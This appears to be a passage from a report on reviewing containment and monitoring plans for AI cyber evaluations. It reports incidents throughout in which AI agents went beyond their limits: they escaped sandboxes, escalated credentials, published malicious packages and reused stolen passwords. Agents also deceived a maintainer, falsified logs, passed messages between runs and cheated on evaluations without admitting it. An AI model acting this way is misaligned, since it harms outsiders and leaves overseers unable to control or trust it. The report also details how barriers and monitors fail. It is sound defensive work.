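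Barrett and colleagues weighed evidence by asking whether it would be more expected if a claim were true than if it were false. Twenty clean runs are certain if no run ever misbehaves and have an 18% chance if runs misbehave at AISI's average rate, so they favour the first claim by about 5.5 to 1. That is some evidence, but not enough to justify starting 40 unfiltered agents. An hour-long rehearsal is even weaker evidence about the third day of a 72-hour run, but it lets the team check whether the alarms work and whether somebody answers them.

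### The decision

Reviewers approve a test if the file is complete, the argument holds and the live check agrees with both. Perhaps more often, they will find a problem that the team can fix. Suppose they discover that the package service in the hypothetical test can reach the internet. They could approve the test on condition that the team loads the necessary software in advance, removes the service and repeats the live check. Conditions like this work because anyone can check before the first run whether the team has met them, which isn't possible with a vague condition such as "improve the monitoring".

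Reviewers are right to refuse a plan when no practical change would make the risk acceptable, or when a less dangerous test would answer the same question. Whether a refusal stops the test depends on their powers and independence.

Raftari suggests a rule that would keep reviewers from letting a plan's strengths make up for one poor part. They would score six parts of the boundary from 0 to 1 (scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response) and take the lowest score as the result. If five parts score 0.9 and the network scores 0.2, the result is 0.2, although the average is 0.78. He gives no reliable way to measure the scores, so the numbers mean little, but the rule is sensible because agents look for the weak part.

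### Expiry and repeat reviews

An approval should cover a named model version, a stated number of runs and a limited period. Raftari would write an expiry date into a machine-readable list of permitted actions and have the control software block every action once the authorisation is no longer valid. Some approvals may need to end sooner. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are actively working on the abilities whose absence made the DeepMind case valid, and they want every safety case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

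Nuclear operators have dealt with the same problem for decades. The US Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026) requires a readiness review before the department's more hazardous nuclear facilities, those in categories 1 and 2, start or restart. The final report must conclude whether they can do so safely. The department's previous order, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), also covered category 3, the least hazardous of the three.

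The Department of Energy's *DOE O 425.1B* (2000), which the department has since replaced several times, lists events that required a new review. In the list, "safety basis" means the documented analysis and set of controls under which a facility may operate. The right-hand column gives a comparable event in an AI evaluation.

| Event at a nuclear facility | Comparable event in an AI evaluation |
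|---|---|
| A shutdown of 6 months (category 1) or 12 months (category 2) | The environment stands unused while other teams change services it shares |
| A substantial change to a process, system or facility | A new model version, more parallel runs, a new tool or a new network route |
| A shutdown because the facility operated outside its safety basis | An agent acts out of scope, or a control fails |
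| Department officials consider a review appropriate | Another laboratory reports an escape from a similar environment |

OpenAI's restart on 7 July makes the third row the most important. Raftari proposes that a team resume only after it has corrected the cause of the incident, not just the last exploit, and a supervised attack on the new controls has failed.

### How well nuclear readiness reviews work

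The nuclear scheme makes start-up depend on a review that combines reading with checks of the physical plant. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025), a separate order for facilities under its nuclear energy office, requires reviewers to verify that safety systems are effective and that the operator has properly implemented the safety basis. According to the department's *Procedure 7. Evaluating and Conducting Readiness Assessments (RAs)*, an assessment can be as simple as a checklist or nearly as extensive as a full review, depending on the facility, and where both the contractor and the department assess a facility, the contractor normally goes first. The department's *DOE-STD-3006-2000* (2000) includes a chart of who should authorise each kind of start-up, so people know before the review begins who will make the decision.

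Readiness reviews have a mixed record. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2007), an independent government body that oversees the US Department of Energy's defence nuclear sites, reported weaknesses in the reviews at several of them. At the Savannah River Site, the contractor began its assessment before the safety analysis it was supposed to use as a standard had been approved. An AI team would make the same mistake if it asked reviewers to examine a test environment while the team was still rewriting the plan.

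Sites also had trouble deciding when they needed a review. In 2005 the board asked whether local procedures were adequate, especially their definitions of a "new" facility and a "substantial modification", according to a letter from the Department of Energy (2007). AI teams change models, prompts and tools far more often than nuclear operators rebuild plants, so vague wording would do more damage. The rule needs to list the changes that require review, as the table does, rather than let the team judge which of its own changes are substantial.

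More recent evidence is mixed. ExchangeMonitor's *Pantex readiness assessment turns up issues, DNFSB says* (2025), about a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, suggests that these assessments still find problems. But the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Safety Oversight Effectiveness* (2022), a staff report on safety oversight in general, found that the Department of Energy relied on its contractors' own assurance systems without enough documented evidence that they worked. The department also lacked documented reviews of whether the rest of its oversight was effective. None of this evidence measures how many accidents readiness reviews have prevented. The precedent supports the conclusion that such reviews are feasible and find faults, and that they can become a formality when nobody checks the reviewers.

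### Delay, cost and false assurance

Barrett and colleagues took three months to complete one round of review and leave open whether a faster cycle is possible. Companies are unlikely to wait three months for permission to run a 72-hour test. A long delay could also reduce safety, since a late test may leave a released model with too few safeguards, and a company in a hurry may choose a weaker test that needs no review.

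But the reviewers worked one day a week. Their total effort was about four person-months, or roughly three weeks for six people working full time. They also had to reconstruct much of what DeepMind had not published, and they covered more than the containment of one test. Incidents cause delays too. Raftari notes that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models after its own incidents, and briefly paused internal ones. Some delay is unavoidable because a live check can't begin until the team has built the environment, which happens shortly before it wants to start testing.

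Reviews are limited partly by a shortage of people. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that some of those are busy running evaluations themselves. At four person-months each, full reviews would be impractical for an institute that tests models regularly. Sorting tests by risk reduces the number of full reviews needed, and software can do routine parts of the live check, such as testing every sandbox for an outside connection. No one has published the cost of reviewing a single containment plan, so how much these measures would save is a guess.

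A company that considers only its own expenses will tend to spend too little on review. In 2026, much of the harm and effort fell on outsiders who had no say in whether the tests went ahead, such as Hugging Face and the volunteer maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive.

False assurance is the most serious of the three objections. An approval may make everyone less careful, even though the reviewers saw the environment only once and may have misunderstood it. Barrett and colleagues warn that having a safety case does not mean the people in charge understand the risks. Raftari describes "nominal approval", in which a person routinely confirms what an agent proposes without examining it. Reviewers who see many similar plans from the same company could slip into the same habit.

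Expiry dates and repeat reviews limit how long a mistaken approval lasts, and the written decision can list what the reviewers did not check, but neither shows how well the reviewers catch problems. To counter nominal approval, Raftari proposes planting forbidden or ambiguous requests among the real ones and counting how often the reviewer rejects them. The same method would work for containment plans. An organisation could give reviewers a file with a missing monitor, or a sandbox with a deliberately open route to a decoy server, and record what they miss. The results would give the first real measure of how reliable an approval is. If a company found that its reviewers missed one open route in three, it would have good reason not to relax its monitoring.

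## Reviewing access rights

An access right is permission to use something, such as a tool, an account, a file, a network connection or the model itself. Access rights limit the damage an agent can do if it misbehaves, and reviewers can examine them without predicting how the agent will behave. Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, which gives each person or program only the rights its task requires. Raftari would apply the rule to each task separately, so that an agent never gets a tool just because another task in the same test may need it.

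### Agents, staff and contractors

Reviewers list the tools the agent can call, the accounts and credentials it holds, the files it can read or change, the machines it can contact and the computing power it can use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, include computing power because an agent that obtained more of it could keep running without anyone's knowledge. They name records that outside evaluators could examine, including permission settings, logs of what agents can reach, and the requests and approvals for each increase in an agent's rights. They know of no outside assessment that has examined such controls at an AI company, so it is unclear how well this would work in practice.

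An agent's read access also needs a justification. In April 2026, an agent that AISI had placed in a sandbox on its own platform worked out who was running it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent with such information can more easily deceive the staff who supervise it.

The access list should name individual staff members, because some can change the firewall and others can use the model with its filters off. Those with access to the unfiltered model might use it for work outside the test, and an agent that stole a staff member's credentials could act with that person's rights.

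When a contractor runs the test, the developer and the contractor may each have only part of the list of access rights, because the developer controls access to the model and the contractor controls the machines and their connections. They have to combine their lists before anyone can review them. CyberScoop reports that after the incident at Irregular, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing, including how it assesses outside evaluators' requests for internet access.

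Reviewers can then ask whether the measurement needs each right, whether a narrower right would work, when the right expires, and who revokes it. For the hypothetical test of 40 runs over 72 hours, the answers might look like this.

| Right | Needed for the measurement? | Smallest version that works | Expires | Who revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line in the sandbox | Yes | No rights on the machine that hosts the sandbox | End of the run | Range operator |
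| Password for the simulated network | Only if the exercise assumes an attacker who already has one | An ordinary user account, different in each run | End of the run | Range operator |
| Software downloads | No, if the team installs the tools beforehand | A read-only copy of selected packages | End of the run | Infrastructure team |
| Staff use of the unfiltered model | Yes, for those who start and repair runs | Named people, with every use logged | End of the 72 hours | Developer's security team |
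| Contractor's administrator account | Only while the contractor is building or repairing the range | The range machines and nothing else | Start of the live check | Developer's security team |

The contractor's account expires before the live check because a change made after the check could invalidate its result. If the contractor needs the account again for a repair, the team has to repeat the check.

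Cancelling an agent's original credential may not end all of its access. OpenAI reports that an agent with administrator rights over the package service created a new user account there, which would have remained after the original credential was cancelled. Whoever revokes rights must therefore also search for accounts and permissions that agents created during the test.

### How two harmless permissions make a path out

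Suppose the agent may write its answer to a results folder. A scoring program outside the sandbox reads the folder and may use the internet to post scores on a dashboard. Each permission looks harmless, but together they give the agent an indirect route:

**agent** → writes to → **results folder** → is read by → **scoring program** → connects to → **public internet**

If the agent can write an answer that makes the scoring program malfunction, it may be able to use the program's connection. A reviewer who checked only whether the sandbox could contact the internet would miss this route. AISI anticipates a related risk in its testing framework, Inspect, where a sandboxed agent might in future use injection attacks, which hide commands in ordinary-looking data, to reach the code that controls the test. Raftari concludes from the OpenAI case that reviews must test what an agent can reach through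 combinations of rights, because controls that look acceptable separately can still form a path.

To map these routes, a reviewer starts with the sandbox and adds everything the agent can write to, send data to or run. For each of these, the reviewer asks which programs read from it or take instructions from it, and what those programs' accounts are allowed to do. The reviewer adds the answers to the map and repeats the questions for each addition until nothing new appears, then marks what the agent must never reach, such as the internet, other runs, the logs and the stop control. The team has to cut or defend every route from the sandbox to any of these. In the example, the team could take away the scoring program's internet access and have a separate program post the scores, accepting only a number from 0 to 100.

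The reviewer should assume that an agent can take control of any program that handles its data. OpenAI now designs its research systems on a similar assumption, that any single service or machine may be compromised. A reviewer who assumed this would have placed the company's package service on a path to the internet from the beginning, without knowing which flaws it contained. The drawback is that nearly every useful test environment will have some path on its map, since even the program that sends commands into the sandbox has to read the output. Reviewers then have to judge how many separate barriers an agent would need to defeat on each path.

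A map drawn from documents may differ from what the team has built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a configuration mistake in the range's router let the model make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The model could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step the designers had intended to require. This shortcut did not lead out of the range. The National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the network's security architecture, but the range still contained the mistake.

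The live check should also try connections that are absent from the map. A map with 12 items has 12 × 11 = 132 possible one-way connections, few enough for software to try them all. Even then, there may be flaws nobody knows about. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. When agents can find unplanned routes that cheaply, removing an unnecessary right is safer than arguing that no route leads from it.

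### One service and 780 pairs of runs

OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for its package service so that they could install software. The credential also let them write files that other agents could read, so they did not need to exploit a security flaw to build their message board.

Suppose the 40 runs in the hypothetical test share a service that they can all write to. Each run can then exchange information with the 39 others, which connects 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of runs that the plan treats as separate.

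These links matter because one agent's discovery can become available to all. Suppose each of 40 runs has a 1% chance of finding a way out on its own. If the runs are separate, the expected number that get out is 0.4. The chance that at least one finds a way out is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If that agent posts the method on a shared message board and all 40 use it, the expected number rises to about 13. The 1% is invented, and in practice some agents would not read the message or act on it, but the example shows why a team can't assess one run and multiply the result by 40.

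The safest arrangement is to give each run its own storage, block other runs from reaching it, and clear it before reusing the machine. If 40 separate services are too expensive, splitting the runs into eight groups of five, each sharing a service, would reduce the number of linked pairs to 80. A shared read-only service is another option, but reviewers need to test whether agents can write to it. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make to the service. Two days later agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names.

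Raftari lists file names, caches, shared error messages and the timing of actions as possible channels. A reviewer can test the simpler ones by leaving a harmless marker in one sandbox and looking for it from the others, though a clean result covers only the channels the reviewer thought to try.

Separate storage also fails if agents can communicate elsewhere. AISI ran its July test in virtual machines that isolated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents could write to the public internet. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that one agent left messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. This was also the agent whose accounts later agents reused.

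Most of the evidence for separation comes from cases where it was missing. Raftari proposes the benefit of separate credentials and storage as a hypothesis for future experiments. Siddik finds that the strongest evidence for separating agents' privileges comes from restricted settings where researchers know all the tools in advance. There is still a good case for separation, because it removes a known channel and the team can estimate what that will require.

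### Credentials, logs and controls

Raftari would give every run its own credentials, with narrow rights and an early expiry date. If 40 agents share a password, investigators cannot tell from the account name which agent used it, and cancelling it interrupts every run. With separate credentials, the team can shut out one agent and leave the others running.

A credential that expires every hour must be renewed 71 times during a 72-hour run, so the renewal service needs review too. In June, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the package service's credential renewal to turn their ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. A safer design keeps renewal outside the sandbox and prevents the renewal program from granting any right that the plan does not list.

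The secrets that an agent is supposed to find during an exercise should be synthetic, meaning that the team invented them and they give no access to anything outside the range. Synthetic secrets can also serve as decoys, known as honeytokens, which raise an alarm when anyone uses them. The team should place decoys only where the exercise gives the agent no reason to look, because otherwise an alarm could mean that the agent was just doing its task.

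Using synthetic secrets in a test does not stop an agent from finding and using real ones elsewhere. On 10 July an OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. CyberScoop reports that in the Irregular test, OpenAI's models also found credentials for the real site and used them. The environment therefore has to block logins to any system outside the test's scope, even when the agent has a working password.

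The agent must not have access to the accounts that write the logs, change permissions and stop the runs. Charnock and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident, in which agents learned to falsify records of their own commands, affecting roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined. They also cite an earlier exercise at Anthropic, in which METR found that changing one setting could make an agent's traffic appear to come from a different program, which the monitors did not cover.

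Reviewers can check this separation from inside a sandbox by trying to delete a log entry, relabel the agent's traffic, extend its credential and disable the stop control. Every attempt should fail, and the logs outside the sandbox should record it.

### Switching off the misuse classifiers

Switching off a misuse classifier gives the agent, and everyone who can direct it, access to abilities that the classifier would block. Reviewers should treat a request to switch one off like a request for any other access right, and ask how it would improve the measurement, which safeguard it would remove and what would replace that safeguard.

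A filter that checks only the attack command may be unable to tell a simulated target from a real one, so it can block the exercise along with the misuse. OpenAI reports that its production filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This suggests that the filters could have prevented the July attack, but would probably have blocked the assigned task as well.

Reviewers should still ask about each safeguard separately, because a team can switch off the classifier and keep others. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell, in some cases to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are OpenAI's own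 results, and the company does not say whether the Codex setup also lowers scores on the permitted task. A team could find out by comparing scores with and without the setup on a small, sealed exercise. If the scores are about the same, the team has no good reason to remove that safeguard. Using a helpful-only model needs its own justification.

The team has deliberately stopped blocking attacks by their content, so the replacement barrier should depend on an action's target. Besides enforcing the expiry date, Raftari's control software would block any action that is not on an approved list, uses an unapproved resource or exceeds a fixed limit for estimated risk. It could then allow an attack on the range but block the same attack on a stranger's server. Estimating risk is the hard part, and he gives no tested method for it, but the approved lists are useful without it.

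One replacement is not enough if a single fault can defeat it. Suppose two barriers each have a 5% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both depend on the same administrator password, an agent that steals it can defeat both, so the second barrier adds almost no protection. OpenAI now plans separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider group of machines. A reviewer would ask whether the two sets of controls share an account, a service or an administrator.

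Permission to run the model without the classifier should name the people who may use the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model should answer only requests from the test's own machines, and the classifier should turn back on automatically when the permission expires. If the team cannot show reviewers a working replacement for the classifier, the reviewers should require the team to keep it on and accept a less informative result.

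## Reviewing internet access and the response to unplanned access

Internet access is the hardest access right to review because nobody can list everything an agent could reach with it. Unlike a password for a single machine, an open connection lets an agent reach every public server and the people who use them. An evaluation team can propose a test with no internet, a few permitted destinations, or open access, and reviewers should ask for different evidence in each case. Every plan also needs a response for when an agent gets online against the rules, as agents did during Irregular's supposedly offline exercises.

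### Does a cyber test need the internet?

Evaluators who want open access argue that it makes tests more realistic. Attackers look up newly published flaws, download tools and rent servers, so a test that denies an agent these resources may underestimate what an attacker could do with it. AISI gave this reason for the open connection in its July test, and also said that agents needed to download tools.

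A team can meet the practical need for internet access without connecting the test to the internet. It can copy the tools into the environment beforehand, using records of earlier runs to see what agents usually download. It can also build simulated versions of outside services, such as a code-sharing site or a mail server. Anthropic said in July that most of its cyber evaluations already run without an internet connection.

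The realism argument is stronger, but no cyber range is fully realistic. According to Help Net Security, AISI's Zero Energy range has no real users, no cloud identity services and no security staff responding to the attack. AISI also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly inside the range's virtual machines. Evaluators accept such gaps and report them next to the score, and could report a missing internet connection the same way.

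A local copy holds only what the team thought to include, so the test provides little evidence of how well an agent finds an unfamiliar tool or uses a recently published flaw. Scores are also harder to compare with those from earlier tests that had open internet access.

A model may also behave differently on a simulated internet. When Anthropic recreated its PyPI incident as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. Simulations can still measure some of what happened in July. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that others install) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

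A team can roughly estimate how much a sealed test understates the agents' success rate with internet access. Suppose agents succeed in 12 of the 40 runs in the hypothetical test, or 30%. The team reads the 28 failures and finds 5 in which the agent was looking for a tool or document that the local copy lacked. If all five would have succeeded with internet access, the success rate would have been 17 in 40, or 42.5%. The developer can plan its safeguards for the higher figure, or the team can add the missing items and repeat those runs. The estimate leaves out runs in which the agent dropped an idea without mentioning it, but making it takes far less work than dealing with an incident.

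### No internet

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains rules for every organisation that tests the company's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, a cyber evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, which software uses to send text to the model and receive its answers. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, and the evaluator verifies the configuration before every evaluation.

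"No internet" therefore still allows one connection in this design, and reviewers need to know what it connects to. A framework such as Inspect calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox itself doesn't need that connection.

Reviewers should demand a complete list of exceptions to the internet block, including services people rarely think of as internet access. Raftari names package managers, logging services and DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, as possible indirect routes. He would enforce the block outside the machines the agent controls, so that an agent that gains administrator rights in its sandbox still cannot change the rules.

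General assurances about a company's security are poor evidence that internet access is controlled in its evaluations. In April, Anthropic began strengthening its defences across the company, including by blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially third-party ones.

### Restricted internet

A restricted plan permits access only to named destinations. Reviewers need to know why each one is permitted and what an agent can do there. Visitors to GitHub, for example, can download tools, but they can also open accounts, propose code changes and write to strangers. A team that permitted GitHub for downloads, with no further limits, would have left open the main route that AISI's agents used in July.

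The rules therefore have to cover actions as well as addresses. A gateway might allow downloads but block uploads, logins and new accounts. This still leaves a small gap, because a download request can carry data out in its web address. A read-only local copy avoids the problem and will often work just as well for the test.

Limits on destinations would still have helped in the PyPI case. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It tried to get a phone number to set up an email account, couldn't find the money to pay for one, and then found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. If PyPI had been the only permitted destination, the model probably couldn't have got the email address it needed to publish.

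Incoming traffic needs rules too. OpenAI reports that in AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to expose a server in its test environment, with attack code on it, to the whole internet. The model used a public tunnelling service, which forwards outside traffic to an otherwise unreachable machine. The setup did not work, but a reviewer who had examined only the list of permitted downloads would not have considered this possibility.

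### Open internet

To justify open access, the team should have to name a measurement that it can't get under either of the other plans. "Attackers have the internet" is too general a reason, because it would justify open access in every cyber test.

As a further condition of giving a pre-release model internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which the model acts outside its declared scope. The malicious PyPI package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. A team that reacted within an hour, as AISI did after its alert, would have been too late for nearly all of them. So reviewers should ask for a control that blocks an action before it takes effect, and refuse a plan that relies on reading the logs afterwards.

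Reviewers can also ask the team to split the test in two. If the purpose is to see how well a model finds and installs unfamiliar tools, the team can give the agent internet access with its misuse classifiers on and no target to attack. The team can then run the attack exercise in a sealed range with the classifiers off. Splitting the test loses some information about how the two abilities combine, but the agent never has internet access while its classifiers are off.

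### AISI's rules since October 2026

On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on the security changes to its evaluations. It now runs its agentic cyber tests with the internet off and blocks outbound traffic at two levels. Automatic checks examine the environment before each run, and the model receives explicit instructions. These changes go further than AISI's first response in August, when it planned finer controls on internet access that would keep as much realism as possible.

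All of AISI's out-of-scope actions in July took place online, so a working block would have prevented them. The second level of blocking and the automatic checks are more relevant to a failure like the one at Irregular, where everybody believed the internet was off. AISI's changes look well matched to the incidents. If they have a weakness, it is probably something that both levels of blocking depend on.

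### How much a second barrier adds

Anthropic says that before its incidents it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A second layer adds less protection the more often both layers fail for the same reason, and even a small overlap matters.

Suppose each of two barriers fails in 1 evaluation out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 evaluation in 10,000.

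Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a wrong setting in a common template. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each barrier also fails for its own separate reasons with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The chance that both fail is then approximately

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925.

The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each barrier's failures, but it makes a double failure almost 11 times as likely. Reviewers can use the same calculation to compare possible improvements.

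| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Two barriers, a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 925 |
| A third barrier with the same shared cause | about 1 in 999 |
| Two barriers that each fail half as often, a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 1,922 |
| Two barriers, a hundredth of failures shared | about 1 in 5,050 |

A third barrier hardly helps if it depends on the same template as the others. Separating the two existing barriers helps much more.

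The starting figure of 1 in 100 is invented, and nobody has published a measured failure rate for these barriers. Raftari warns that multiplying the reliability of layers is valid only if their failures are approximately independent, and wants correlated failures measured. A capable agent also searches for weak points, so a barrier's failure rate may rise with each new model. Reviewers can use the calculation to choose between designs, but they shouldn't accept a figure such as "1 in 10,000" as the actual risk of a test.

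### Checking that nothing outside answers

The reviewer should run the live check for a sealed test from inside the sandbox, with the same account and tools as the agent. The reviewer tries to look up an outside domain name, then connect directly to an outside IP address, because blocking name lookups does not stop an agent that already knows the address. The reviewer repeats both attempts through every service the sandbox can use, such as a software mirror or a log collector.

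Getting no reply to a connection test is not enough to show that the sandbox is isolated, because a firewall may block incoming replies while still letting data out. To detect this, the reviewer sets up a server outside the environment and watches for anything that arrives from the sandbox. The reviewer should also run the same test from a machine with internet access. If the test reports no connection there either, the test is broken.

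Software can repeat the check during the runs, as Raftari recommends. Checking all 40 sandboxes in the hypothetical test every ten minutes for 72 hours takes 40 × 432 = 17,280 checks. At 200 actions an hour, an agent could still take about 33 actions between two checks, so repeated checks limit the damage but do not replace the block.

Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first analyses the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It does this under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. This tests the sandbox against the same abilities it will later have to withstand. But a model might find a way out and not report it, so the reviewers need records from outside the sandbox as well as the model's own account.

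### Checking the names of fictional targets

To avoid the name collisions that occurred in Irregular's exercises, someone has to check every name in the prompts, documents and simulated machines against real domains and companies. The team should repeat the check shortly before the test, since someone could have registered one of the names as a domain since the first check.

A name in an exercise can be dangerous even if it matches nothing real. Anthropic says that in the PyPI incident, a document in the exercise told the fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist. Mythos 5 found that the package was missing and published a malicious one under that name. A reviewer who only searched for matching names would have found none and approved the exercise.

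Reviewers should therefore ask whether an outsider, or the agent, could register each name. The team can use domains with endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. These domains make the exercise look less real. If that matters, the team can register ordinary-looking domains and package names and keep control of them until the test is over.

### What to tell the model

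None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the targets, permitted actions and network limits, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if a connection turns out to exist. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false in all four incidents, and a model that still believes it may conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the simulation.

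The model also needs instructions for what to do if it finds a connection. For the hypothetical test, the prompt could read: "Use only the machines on this list. Treat every other system as real. If another system responds, stop contacting it, report what you have done and end the run."

With this wording, the model doesn't have to decide whether the internet is real. Anthropic found that its internal research model spent a long time investigating that question and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Further probing may also harm the system the model is trying to identify.

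The agent needs a working way to end the run, which it lacked in the January incident. Raftari proposes separate commands for reporting a blocked task, asking for a review and stopping. If the agent reports an unplanned connection, the scoring program should record it as a fault in the environment, because counting the report as a failed task gives the agent an incentive to keep going.

AISI had previously thought it unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. Anthropic's re-runs suggest that they would help with some models, such as Opus 4.7, and much less with others, such as Mythos 5. Reviewers should insist on clear instructions because they take almost no effort to write, but should not count them as one of the barriers.

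### When an agent reaches the internet anyway

The response plan has to name the people who will act and give each a deadline. Raftari recommends appointing an incident lead who can pause related runs across teams, and agreeing on notification duties before the test. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) give US federal agencies standard procedures for coordinating their response with other affected organisations. An evaluation team can use much of that structure, though its position is unusual because its own agent gained the unauthorised access.

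The deadlines below are proposals for the hypothetical test. At least the one for stopping runs and isolating the machines is realistic, because AISI did both within about an hour.

| Time after the first sign | Action | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Block all traffic into and out of the environment, for every run | Automatic control |
| 15 minutes | Confirm the block, halt related runs and call the incident lead | Person on call |
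| 1 hour | Cancel the agents' credentials, save the evidence and alert any platform where an agent has published something | Security team |
| 4 hours | Tell the model's developer, the contractor and the owners of systems known to be affected | Incident lead |
| 24 hours | Warn other organisations that use the same environment | Contractor |
| 7 days | Finish checking all runs and send corrected notices | Incident lead |

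The block has to cover every run, because agents may share a route or instructions for finding it. AISI also disabled internal access to its most capable models while it investigated. Cutting the connection does not remove what an agent has already put on the internet. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that malware from AISI's agents ran in at least 53 GitHub repositories, where projects keep their code online. After GitHub suspended the accounts involved, an agent posed as a human and asked for them to be restored. The platform therefore needs a list of the agents' accounts and a warning that requests from them are not genuine.

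The team should save evidence before anyone deletes it, including copies of messages and files on outside sites. It also needs the prompts, commands, network logs, model reasoning and machine settings, and continued access to the exact model version. Anthropic could not have done its re-runs without the transcripts and the models. Someone should also compare the number of runs started with the number of transcripts searched, because a search can miss a whole set of runs, as Anthropic's first search did.

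Victims may not learn of an intrusion unless the team tells them. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in its first three incidents and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. The team has a record of what the agent did, so it can tell a victim which accounts and files to check. If the victim does not respond, the team can try the hosting company or a national cyber incident centre. The list of people to notify should include anyone whose credentials the agent used and anyone it tried to deceive. GitHub helped AISI notify the users whom the agents had contacted, which suggests that teams should arrange contacts at large platforms in advance.

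Notices in 2026 took days. Anthropic found its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday. The intrusions were already weeks or months old, so the weekend may have made little difference, but a similar delay could matter a great deal while stolen credentials are still in use. AISI detected its incident on 28 July, and OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August. AISI had to examine 122 runs in that time, but it could have sent a short warning before it finished, since it knew on the first morning that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real project.

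An early notice should give times, addresses, accounts and known damage, and leave any explanation of the model's motives for later. When Anthropic revised its July explanation in September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' statements about their own beliefs. A victim deciding which passwords to change does not need to know the model's motives, and waiting for an explanation of them would delay the warning.

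## Reviewing the monitoring

The deadlines in a response plan start at the first sign of trouble, so the plan depends on somebody noticing that sign. Business Standard reports that AISI's alert in July came from an agent's use of an anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub. This was partly luck, because an agent with an ordinary connection might have carried on for longer. Reviewers need to find out what the team's monitors can detect, how often they miss a violation, and whether a person would act on an alert.

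### What monitors can watch

Most monitoring relies on the four sources in the table, and each has gaps.

| What the monitor watches | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Actions: the commands an agent sends to its tools, and the results | An attempt to log in to a system off the target list | The purpose of a harmless-looking command, and what a downloaded program does once it starts |
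| Network traffic | A connection to a forbidden address, or an unusual amount of data leaving | The content of encrypted messages, and misuse of a permitted site |
| Written reasoning: the text a model produces while working out its next step | A plan to break a rule, before the agent acts on it | Anything the model does not write down |
| Contact between runs | The same password, file name or phrase in runs that should be separate | Coded messages, and contact through outside sites |

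OpenAI also uses activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A contractor that can only send text to the model and read its answers cannot run such probes.

A monitor that reads one transcript at a time may miss contact between runs. For example, one agent might save a file with an odd name and another might open it, and each step looks routine on its own. The monitor has to compare runs to find the connection.

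Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for monitoring. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an AISI study that ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, and they admitted it less than half the time when AISI asked.

### Before, during and after an action

A monitor prevents the most harm if it can act before a command runs. After the Claude hacking incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it stops the command from running, closes the task and notifies a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

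AISI made real-time monitoring one of three conditions for resuming its highest-risk evaluations. Its new monitor is a language model that reads an agent's messages and tool calls (single requests to a tool) and can hold a step until a human has reviewed it. A weaker monitor that sees only the agent's actions serves as a backup.

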